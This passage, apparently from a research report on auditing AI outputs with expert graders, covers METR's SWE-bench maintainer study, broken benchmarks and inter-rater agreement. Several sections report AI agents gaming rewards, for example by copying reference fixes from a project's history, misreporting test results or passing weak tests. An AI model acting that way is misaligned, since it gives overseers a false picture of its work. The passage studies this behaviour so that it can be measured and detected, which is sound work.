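All of these designs can describe a single version of a model, but an auditor needs outputs from several versions to find out whether training made a shortcut more common. Wang and colleagues, who planted known biases in an automated judge, also built an AI agent that searches training records for the point where gaming began. They examined four of its searches in detail to see which outputs it had read.

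In one training run, the judge gave extra points for words such as "empower", and the researchers dated the start of gaming to step 116. In one search, an agent compared little more than the first and last saved outputs. It identified the shortcut but dated its start to step 631, the last recorded step. In a more successful search, the agent used a different language model and dated the start to step 115. It sampled outputs from the early, middle and late parts of training, identified the wording, counted how often it appeared at different steps, and then read more closely around the point where the count rose.

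Based on these cases, Wang and colleagues advise human auditors to identify a possible shortcut, measure how common it is in a few widely spaced versions, and then read more outputs from around the time it spread, rather than reading only the latest high-scoring outputs. The evidence is convincing if the shortcut was rare or weak at first, rose sharply, and continued to earn reward afterwards.

The earlier versions matter because a shortcut can look like ordinary style. In another run, the planted bias rewarded health answers that ended with an invitation to "feel free" to ask more. An auditor who saw only the final version might take that invitation for politeness.

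Reading a few outputs at regular intervals may not be enough. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler monitor that read three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. It missed the gaming in three of the six runs where it occurred. The small sample may be only part of the reason, since the monitor judged each step separately and could not compare early outputs with late ones.

Wang and colleagues used a stratified sample of 120 outputs. They drew 30 from each of four training runs, with ten from before gaming began, ten from around its start and ten from after it. They shuffled the outputs and hid the training step and the reward, and then five of the researchers graded how visible the shortcut was in each output. A reader who knew that an output came from late in training might have expected to find the shortcut and graded it accordingly. The equal numbers ensured that readers saw enough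 outputs from each period. To estimate how common the shortcut was over a whole run, the researchers would have had to weight each period by its share of all the outputs.

The advice about successive versions has not been tested with human auditors. It comes from four searches by an AI agent, in which the shortcuts were mostly easy to spot from surface features such as favourite words, self-praise and fixed templates. If a model learned to invent plausible facts, an auditor would have no phrase to count, and experts would have to check the claims in every version.

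### Using audited outputs to correct the training

A developer can also use audit results to change how the model learns. In the digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues, where the checker looked only at the last two digits, the researchers audited a random sample of accepted responses during training. Whenever an audit found a wrong answer, they adjusted the training to make such answers less likely. They restricted this adjustment so that it would slow the rise in the checker's acceptance rate as little as possible. Without the restriction, suppressing wrong answers can also suppress correct ones, because the same model parameters produce both.

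Auditing every accepted response raised correctness on new prompts to 97.2%, only two percentage points more than auditing a random quarter of them. The smaller sample probably worked almost as well because the wrong answers had a lot in common, so auditing some of the answers copied from the hints also provided information about the rest for training.

In a separate simulation, Moya and colleagues fixed the set of responses to audit in advance. Errors remained common at the end of training when the set covered only a small part of the possible errors, but nearly disappeared when it covered more of them. With a fixed set, the model can still earn reward from errors the audits don't cover.

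The language-model experiment tested a simplified version of the problem, with a model of about half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and audit labels that contained no mistakes. A quarter of the accepted responses is also a very large sample for human experts, who would have to grade 25,000 outputs if a model had 100,000 accepted. With a much smaller sample, each error the auditor finds must stand for many more, so the correction becomes noisier and a single update may even make errors more likely.

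A developer who uses the experts' grades to correct training still needs a new random sample to measure the result, because the model may have learned to satisfy the experts on the graded outputs without improving on the rest.

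## How is an output graded, and what does a gap from the automatic score show?

After the auditor draws the sample, experts grade each output. Suppose an AI agent wrote a patch, a set of changes to a program's code, to fix a reported bug. The patch has passed the automatic tests, and a programmer who knows the project must now decide whether it is good enough. The auditor has to settle several things before the programmer opens it.

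### Grading one output

The auditor starts by writing down what counts as a failure. Without a written definition, one grader may reject a patch for a missing comment while another accepts a patch that fixes half the bug, and either may become stricter halfway through. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives such a definition for AI agents that operate websites and desktop software. For each run that a benchmark had marked as failed, graders chose one of four verdicts: the agent failed, the automatic checker was wrong, the task was impossible, or the record did not show which. The last option meant graders didn't have to guess. The researchers first tried the definition on eight runs, which they left out of the results.

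The definition needs updating as models fail in new ways. *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents in long conversations, comes with a list of 13 faults, such as misreporting a test result or finding the finished fix in the project's history. The researchers read trajectories after each batch and add rules for new faults, which takes about one person-day per batch. If an auditor adds a rule late in an audit, the experts have to regrade the earlier outputs. Otherwise, a rise in failures may only reflect the longer list.

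The auditor also hides who or what wrote the patch, because a label can change the grade. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), an experiment on literary style, readers' choices shifted by 13.7 percentage points towards whichever text carried a human author's name. AI labels may matter less to programmers. For *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code under randomly assigned labels. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to the ratings, although the researchers did not check whether each engineer had noticed it. Labelling the author as junior rather than senior lowered the ratings of the code's quality, readability and security.

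Almost all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, where only reviewers who had not adopted AI marked down colleagues for using it. An auditor rarely knows which kind of reviewer is on the panel, and removing the source label takes little effort. But hiding the source also removes information reviewers normally use. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners. They did not describe AI authorship alone as a reason to reject a change, but they wanted a person who could explain the change and take responsibility for it later. In a blind audit nobody answers for any patch, so the acceptance rate may differ from the rate in ordinary work.

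For the same reason, graders should record their own grades before seeing the proxy's result or each other's grades. A programmer who knows that a patch passed every test may read it less carefully.

Next, the auditor decides which tools and records the grader may use. A programmer who can run a patch will find faults that are hard to see by reading it, and a lawyer who can look up citations will find invented ones. Some gaming is visible only in the trajectory. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which coding agents found the original human fix in a project's version history and used it. Such a patch may look excellent because a human expert wrote most of it. But a trajectory often includes the agent's explanation of its work, which could persuade the grader. The auditor can reduce this risk by having the grader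 grade the patch before seeing the trajectory.

The simplest way to grade an output is to accept or reject it. This suits measuring the gap between experts and a proxy that also passes or fails each output. A rubric with several scores shows where the work is weak, but graders may disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4. Graders can also compare two outputs and choose the better one. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), this often produces more agreement than ratings from 1 to 5 because the task is simpler. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses this method to compare AI work with an expert's on professional tasks such as accounting. It hides who produced each output and balances the order so that neither side benefits from its position. The judge in that study is a language model, but the same precautions work for people. Such comparisons, like OpenAI's ranking of health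 answers, don't give an error rate.

The grader then records the reason for the grade and their confidence in it. The reason distinguishes a patch that fails to fix the bug from one with confusing variable names, and the confidence rating shows which grades need to be checked again.

The auditor mixes control items of known quality in with the real outputs. A grader who rejects many patches known to be good is too strict or inconsistent, and one who accepts planted faults is overlooking defects. The auditor can also use the control items to correct the overall result.

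The auditor needs a way to settle disputes, or the result may depend on who graded which output. Two of the researchers working with Luo and colleagues independently labelled 39 runs and disagreed on eight, and the same person was harsher each time. Dong and colleagues had two language models grade 150 runs, then had two groups of people independently review all 74 runs on which the models disagreed. A majority vote settled the remaining disputes. The groups also reviewed 30 runs on which the models agreed.

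### METR's maintainer study

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, used many of these steps to check the well-known benchmark SWE-bench Verified (METR, 2026). The benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 open-source software projects. In each task, the model receives a description of a real problem and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch without seeing the tests used to grade it.

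METR wanted to know whether the projects would use the patches that pass. It recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, or "merges". Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five AI models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. As control items, they also reviewed 47 patches that human programmers had written for the same kind of task and that the projects had merged.

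METR did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from. It sent out the patches in rounds, each with at most one patch per problem, and later found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient when they saw the same problem again. For each patch, the maintainers either accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, estimated how close the patch was to acceptable, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

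The conditions differed from ordinary review. Projects normally run automatic checks on each proposed change, but METR could not keep these working on old versions of the code, so the maintainers judged the patches without them. METR instead told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests, which may have made them more trusting. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests in the patches, which helped the AI models because nobody had asked the models to write any.

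The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had already merged all of them. On average, they rated these patches as about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over details that maintainers disagree about.

METR therefore reported the AI results as a share of the human result. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, METR divides that by the human rate of 68% and reports 50%. This assumes that reviewers who reject about a third of patches good enough to merge would also reject about a third of equally good AI patches. The test scores need no adjustment because all of the human patches pass the tests. METR counted any AI patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected.

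Before the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 35 percentage points below the test score, averaged over the five models. After the adjustment, it was about 24 points below. Roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. The gap also depends on the project and on how strictly one defines success:

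| Measure of success | Average gap below the test score |
|---|---|
| Accepted, before adjustment | 34.9 points |
| Accepted, after adjustment | 24.2 points |
| At least 80% of the way to acceptable, before adjustment | 23.8 points |
| Accepted, after adjustment, scikit-learn only | 18.3 points |
| Accepted, after adjustment, Sphinx only | 23.3 points |
| Accepted, after adjustment, pytest only | 43.1 points |

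Since pytest had a single maintainer, the large gap there could come from the project's standards or from one strict reviewer.

The adjustment is rough. With only 47 human patches, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%. A model with 34% acceptance would then get an adjusted score between 43% and 62%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Some maintainers may also have recognised human patches that were already part of their project. If so, they probably accepted more of them than they would have otherwise, which makes the adjusted gap look too large. The adjustment also doesn't correct for faulty patches that the maintainers accepted.

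METR sorted the rejections into failures of core functionality, damage to other parts of the code, and poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignores the project's conventions. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts moved from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality.

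The gap may have been growing, though METR calls the evidence for this weak. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, but with a standard error of 5.5 points, this could be chance. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when counting only models that were the best available at release. On scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

METR also estimated the length of task that each model can complete 50% of the time, measuring length by how long a person would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates are unstable because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks, but the difference is large.

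The agents had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that the agents were unable to write acceptable patches. The study covers only one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and its newest model dates from September 2025.

### Did the models game the tests?

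Most of the 24-point gap could have causes other than reward gaming, although gaming would produce a similar gap. Many rejections were about style and project standards, which the tests do not measure. A badly written patch that works passes the tests exactly as often as a well-written one, so the reward neither encourages bad writing nor corrects it.

Rejections for core functionality are more suspicious, because the patch passed the tests without fixing the problem. Even these patches may be genuine partial fixes that happened to pass incomplete tests. The agents could not see the tests, so they could not easily have stored the expected answers in a table, as the fake compiler in *SpecBench* did. A model could still have learned a general habit that helps patches pass hidden tests, such as handling only the example in the bug report. The maintainers' reasons alone are not enough to tell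 such a habit from a lack of skill.

Another part of the gap comes from the lack of revision. The human patches were finished work that a project had merged, while the AI patches were first attempts. If each agent had received one round of comments, reviewers would probably have accepted some of the patches they rejected, without any change to the model.

METR's study shows that test scores overstate how useful the patches were, but it leaves open whether the models gamed the tests. METR did not compare one model before and after training on test results, which would have shown whether that training raised the number of patches that pass without solving the problem.

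### Tests that reject correct work

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that METR used. At least six software engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description. In one task, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests check all three problems that the original human change fixed, but the description covers only one.

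The audit targeted tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The engineers found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the tasks they did not examine. This matters for METR's result because METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch the tests rejected. METR had checked this assumption on 27 problems, which were not a random sample, and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. If the tests rejected good patches more often than that, the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

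In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported similar faults in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In the first, AI agents that could run the tests investigated each task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They judged it from the description, the tests and the human solution before reading the AI's analysis, and sent disagreements and uncertain cases for further review. The engineers identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the public set.

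OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation. Some tests demand details that the description leaves out, some descriptions are incomplete or misleading, and some tests check so little that an unfinished patch can pass. The engineers and the AI agents differed most about these weak tests, which are the fault that would reward gaming. The engineers chose them as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI process in 4.1%. The true share may be higher than 30%, because no engineer reviewed the 445 tasks the filter had cleared. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since a faulty benchmark can make its models look worse than they are.

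Automatic checkers also fail correct work outside programming. Dong and colleagues found that 15.3% of the 150 failure verdicts in their study of website and desktop tasks were wrong. In one case, an agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the checker marked the answer wrong. The study covered only failed runs, so it cannot show how many passes were undeserved.

When a proxy makes both kinds of mistake, they partly cancel out in the proxy–expert gap. In this invented example, experts grade 100 patches, including ones that failed the tests:

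| | Experts accept | Experts reject |
|---|---|---|
| Tests accept | 45 | 25 |
| Tests reject | 10 | 20 |

The tests accept 70 patches and the experts accept 55, so the gap is 15 points. But they disagree about 35 patches, because the experts reject 25 that passed the tests and accept 10 that failed. If 25 of the 30 failed patches had been good instead of 10, the experts would also have accepted 70, and the gap would have been zero even though 25 of the patches that passed were bad. An auditor should therefore report both kinds of disagreement as well as the gap.

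Tests that are too strict can also reward memorization. If a correct patch fails unless it uses a name the task never mentions, a model can pass by remembering the original code, so a pass on such a task is more suspicious than a failure. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes about a parameter that the task never mentioned.

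### Gaming that leaves no gap

An agent can also game a test and still produce work that experts would accept. Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had language models examine 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks and separate legitimate passes from unearned ones. They counted an unearned pass as reward hacking only if the run showed that the agent knowingly chose a specific way around the task, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. The other unearned passes included incomplete or wrong work that a weak test had accepted.

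On SWE-bench Pro, reward hacking was found on 24% of the tasks examined for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for the later Claude Fable 5, and 68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A task counted if any successful attempt involved hacking. The newest models had much lower rates, with 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The models did not all run under the same conditions, and the sets of tasks were small, so the figures do not measure a fixed tendency in each model.

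In many of these runs, the agent had found the reference solution in the project's history. A maintainer who graded only the finished patches would probably have accepted most of the copied ones, and the proxy–expert gap would have been close to zero. Whether the copying is a fault depends on the true objective. A customer who needs a bug fixed may be glad that the agent found an existing fix, but the pass doesn't tell a developer whether the agent can write one itself. The auditor has to settle this in the written definition before grading starts.

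Other researchers use similar rules. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) checks whether the agent had access to something it should not have had, whether it used it, and whether using it affected the score. *UserSWE* records failed attempts to cheat as well as successful ones, but treats the score as untrustworthy only if the cheating changed the verdict. These rules can establish that an agent exploited a test in a particular run, but not that training encouraged it to.

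### Rejected work without gaming

Experts can also reject work that the automatic score did not accept. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting changes in the data given to a prediction model. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and additional computing power for experiments to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the result.

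The graders rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had done all the engineering with almost no help, but relied on small or hand-picked data and drew conclusions that did not follow from their experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues also read the agents' records and code and found no significant reward hacking. The agents had not hidden or misreported results to look better, and they had dropped their more attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Some of the collaborators thought settling too early for a negative result was similar to reward hacking. But the agents' own automated reviewer did not reward this, since it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

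The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but two papers are far too few to estimate how often such work fails. If half of all AI-run studies deserved acceptance, two chosen at random would both deserve rejection a quarter of the time.

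## How often do experts agree?

In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their own projects had already merged, so a second expert may well grade an output differently from the first. An auditor can measure how often experts disagree by having two of them independently grade some of the same outputs.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs on which two experts give the same verdict. Suppose two experts read the same 200 outputs and flag the ones they consider faulty:

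| | Second expert flags | Second expert clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert flags | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| First expert clears | 12 | 170 | 182 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The two experts agreed on 178 of 200 outputs (89%), but both cleared 170 of those. Of the 30 outputs that at least one expert flagged, both flagged only 8.

Two experts would often agree even if they flagged outputs at random. The first flags 9% of outputs and the second flags 10%, so by chance they would both flag 0.9% (0.09 × 0.10) and both clear 81.9% (0.91 × 0.90). Chance agreement is therefore 82.8%. Kappa measures how far the experts get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

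kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.89 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828), or about 0.36. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

When faults are rare, percentage agreement is misleadingly high because two graders who clear almost every output will agree on most of them. A grader who cleared all 200 outputs without opening them would agree with the second expert on 180, or 90%, which is more than the first expert's 89%, but would have a kappa of zero. If faults were common and each expert flagged half of the outputs, chance agreement would be only 50%, and 89% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78.

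*LAMUS* (2026), a study of arguments in US court decisions, reproduces a widely used scale from 1977. The scale labels a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". These labels are conventions, so a "substantial" kappa of 0.61 is not necessarily good enough for an audit.

Kappa also becomes unstable when faults are rare. If each expert had also flagged just two of the outputs that only the other flagged, agreement would have risen from 89% to 91%, but kappa would have jumped from 0.36 to 0.52. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a real case in which two annotators graded a language model's summaries of legal issues from 1 to 5. Almost every summary scored well. For legal language, the annotators' average grades were 4.89 and 4.79, and they gave the same grade 89% of the time. The researchers warn that kappa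 is not informative on its own when most items receive the same rating. An auditor should therefore publish the four counts in the table as well as the kappa.

A low kappa affects the overall rate less than it affects the verdicts on single outputs. The first expert would report that 9% of the outputs are faulty and the second 10%, even though they mostly flagged different ones. But if the auditor counts only outputs that both experts flagged, the rate is 4%, and if one flag is enough, it is 15%. The auditor needs to choose which rule to use before seeing the grades.

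### Professionals and physicians

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with experienced professionals on work from 44 occupations. For 220 tasks, other professionals from the same occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, such as spreadsheets or slide decks. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Agreement between the professionals was 71%.

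Graders could prefer the AI's work, prefer the human's, or declare a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues gave each pair of graders an agreement score of 1 if they made the same choice, 0.5 if only one declared a tie, and 0 if they had opposite preferences. The researchers averaged these scores over every pair of graders for a piece of work, and then over all the work by a given model that had at least two graders.

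They considered kappa less suitable for scores with three ordered values, though weighted versions exist for such scales. Without a correction for chance, 71% agreement is hard to interpret. If graders never declared ties and chose each side half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and 71% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42.

Agreement was higher for weaker models, whose work the graders could more easily tell apart from the human's. Chance may explain part of the difference. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work, the weakest model's in the study, in 12.5% of comparisons and GPT-5's in 39%. Ignoring ties, two graders who chose at random at those rates would agree on 78% of the GPT-4o comparisons but only 52% of the GPT-5 ones. Percentage agreement can therefore fall as a model improves, even if the graders are as careful as before.

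Physicians disagreed to a similar extent in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI answers to health questions. Each physician read a conversation and decided whether the model's response met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Nearly every case had exactly two graders, and the physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases. But 77% of all verdicts were "met", so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.36, the same as in the invented example.

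Borgohain and Mariathas also cite OpenAI's original paper, which put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%. This is lower than 77.5%, probably because it comes from a measure that gives the less common "not met" verdicts as much weight as the "met" ones.

Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between the criteria explained 15.8%, because some are harder to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, and neither the medical specialty nor the length of the response explained much of it. Some of it may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, but no physician graded the same case twice, so this can't be measured from the data.

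### Lawyers and mathematicians

In law, *LEXam* (2025) had three legal experts grade 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. Their average weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.49. The correlation between their grades was higher, at 0.70. If one grader is always two points harsher than another, weighted kappa falls but the correlation does not, so the experts probably agreed more about which answers were better than about what grade they deserved.

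*AIReg-Bench* (2025) had three people with legal training judge whether each of a set of technical documents complied with the EU's AI Act. Their agreement was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle rating scales and more than two graders. The researchers consider this too low for strong conclusions. In *GreekBarBench* (2025), two licensed lawyers reached an alpha of 0.74 when grading AI answers to Greek bar exam questions. They scored the facts, the cited laws and the analysis separately, which may have raised agreement because they did not have to decide how much a wrong citation should lower an overall grade. But the two studies used different tasks and graders, so the comparison is only suggestive.

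Experts can disagree even about mathematical proofs. In *GTBench* (2026), experts graded AI models' proofs in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Two of the experts had a kappa of 0.77 on the models' direct answers, but only 0.48 when the models had been told to reason step by step. Another pair had kappas between 0.52 and 0.57. According to the paper, the differences arose partly because experts giving partial credit drew the line between a flawed proof and a mostly correct one in different places.

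### Reviews of hospital deaths

Physicians have judged one another's work from patient records for decades. A reviewer reads the record of a patient who died in hospital and decides whether better care would have prevented the death. As in many expert audits, the reviewer sees only the written record.

In 1999, the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors kill between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had already begun studying how far physicians agree on such judgements, and they published their study in 2001. According to Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001), their reviewers rated 22.7% of the deaths of patients in active care as at least possibly preventable, and 6% as probably or definitely preventable.

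*Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed these American reviews, which covered 111 deaths, together with reviews of 191 deaths in Britain. It measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between the cases. This was 0.23 for a single American review and 0.27 for a British one, so about three quarters of the variation was noise, even though the reviewers were practising physicians and had all been trained, the British ones for a day and a half.

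The noise also inflated the number of deaths that seemed preventable. In both countries, reviewers judged the death probably or definitely preventable in about 9% of reviews. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues used a statistical model to remove the reviewers' inconsistency, fewer than 1% of deaths remained in those categories. Most deaths were well below the line between "uncertain" and "probably preventable", so random errors moved many more deaths above it than below it. Forster, O'Rourke and Shojania (2007), in *Combining ratings from multiple physician reviewers helped to overcome the uncertainty*, also found that a single reviewer tends to overestimate how often care went wrong, and that several reviewers are more accurate.

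An audit that counts flags from single experts can overstate how common gaming is in the same way when gaming is rare. The statistical correction removes only inconsistency, so it cannot recover faults that most reviewers miss.

Lucian Leape, who helped write the Institute of Medicine report, objected to Hayward and Hofer's study in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (Leape, 2001). He noted that only 62 of the 111 deaths had more than one review, that the number of reviews per death ranged from 1 to 14, and that older veterans in seven hospitals do not represent the country. These are good reasons not to use the study to estimate deaths nationally. The finding of low reliability is better supported, because the British data gave nearly the same figure with different patients.

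### How much do more graders help?

If graders make independent errors, averaging their grades cancels out some of the noise. Let *r* be the reliability of one grader, meaning the share of the variation that reflects real differences between outputs. The other 1 − *r* is noise, and averaging *k* graders shrinks it to (1 − *r*)/*k*. The reliability of the average is then *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*). Multiplying the top and bottom by *k* gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

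reliability of *k* graders = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For *r* = 0.36, three graders give 1.08 / 1.72, or 0.63, and five give 1.80 / 2.44, or 0.74.

| Reliability of one grader | Three graders | Five graders | Twelve graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The first row matches the hospital reviews. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues calculate that if a single review has a reliability of about 0.25, a hospital would need 12 independent reviews of the same death to reach 0.8. In *GDPval*, where each comparison took over an hour, three professionals graded each piece of work.

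Strictly, *r* should be an intraclass correlation, not a kappa, but for yes-or-no verdicts the two are nearly equal if the experts flag outputs about equally often, as they do in the example with 200 outputs. The formula also applies to an average, such as the share of graders who flagged an output. A majority vote discards some of that information because it treats a 3–2 split the same as a unanimous verdict.

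An auditor whose experts can do 600 gradings can have 600 outputs graded once or 200 graded three times. Three grades per output are worth having if each verdict matters, for example because the developer will use it to correct training. For estimating an overall rate, the larger sample is usually more informative, provided that experts grade a random part of it twice to let the auditor estimate and correct for the noise. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues add that such corrections require a more or less random assignment of reviewers to cases, which rules out having each hospital's own staff review its deaths. The same problem would arise if an AI company's experts graded only its own model.

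### What do experts disagree about?

Some disagreements are about facts, as when one programmer notices that a patch deletes a user's file and another doesn't. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared graduate and undergraduate assistants who marked the same student proofs. The assistants agreed on 87% of the grades for solution quality, and when they differed, it was often because one of them had missed an error.

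Discussion works well here because the grader who saw the error can show it to the others. Having more graders makes it more likely that somebody will notice the error, but the auditor must not settle the disagreement by vote. If one lawyer out of three discovers that a cited case does not exist, a majority vote would clear the answer, so somebody should look up the case instead.

Experts may also disagree because the record lacks a relevant fact. Separately from the grading, groups of physicians had sorted some of the HealthBench conversations by what made them uncertain. Graders split on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the question was ambiguous. They split on 13.4% where the information was complete but the medicine was unsettled, and on 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. An auditor can therefore reduce some disagreement by giving graders the context they need, but the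 effect is limited because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Having an official answer improves agreement much more. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers graded a model's answers to legal questions using the official answer and the relevant laws. They agreed with a kappa of 0.88, and the researchers note that the task did not require legal expertise. But auditors of deployed outputs rarely have an official answer to use.

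Other disagreements are about standards. Two maintainers may both understand a patch and still differ on whether working code in an unfamiliar style is good enough to merge. Hayward told Patient Safety Alert that many of the "errors" in hospital records were differences of opinion about difficult decisions in very sick patients.

A rubric can settle such questions if somebody has the authority to decide them, as when a project requires tests with every change. No rubric covers every case, though. The HealthBench physicians all worked from written criteria and still split on more than a fifth of cases. Criteria that called for a value judgement produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones, but wording accounted for only about 1% of the disagreement. No group worked without criteria, so the data do not show how much worse agreement would have been.

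Graders still disagree after training together. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) reports kappas between 0.45 and 0.64 for experts who rated conversations for skills such as resolving conflicts, after several rounds of calibration.

When standards are in dispute, discussion can make experts appear to agree more widely than they do. Physicians who review hospital records in pairs and talk through their differences come to agree much more with their partner, but hardly any more with physicians in other pairs. Each pair seems to settle on its own standard. An auditor should therefore calculate kappa from the grades experts recorded before they talked, because kappa measured afterward would overstate how well another panel would reproduce the result. Adding graders gives a steadier estimate of the profession's average opinion, but it does not reduce disagreement within the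 profession.

Experts can also agree on the fault and the standard but disagree on the severity. In the study of proof marking, the human assistants and a language model often found the same mistake, but the model rated it as more serious because the rubric didn't define "major" and "minor" errors. Definitions with examples should help, such as a rule that an error is major if the conclusion no longer follows. Experts' severity ratings can also be averaged, since a grade halfway between "minor" and "major" is meaningful, but a disagreement about whether a case exists has to be settled by checking.

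*GDPval* shows why auditors should record severity separately, since a count of losses combines very different results. Patwardhan and colleagues took the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human professional and asked other professionals how bad its work was. The most common answer was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that were catastrophic. In another 23%, the new grader thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's.

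### Agreement on a wrong answer

Kappa measures agreement between experts, so it can be high even when they are wrong. Suppose 40 of 200 outputs are faulty. The fault is obvious in 20 of them, but experts can find it in the other 20 only by running the code. Two experts who read the code without running it flag the 20 obvious cases and clear everything else. Their agreement is 100% and their kappa is 1, but they have missed half of the faults. More experts working the same way would miss them too. The Spearman–Brown formula would not reveal the problem, because errors that all graders share count as part of the real signal.

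Experts share errors when they have the same training, the same missing information or the same expectations. In *Unexpected death within 72 hours of emergency department visit*, reviewers looked for medical errors in the care of patients who had died soon after arriving at hospital. They did not see each other's verdicts, and their agreement was very strong. But they all knew the patient had died, and the researchers accept that this may have biased both reviewers in the same direction. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues cite evidence that physicians judge care more harshly when they know it ended badly.

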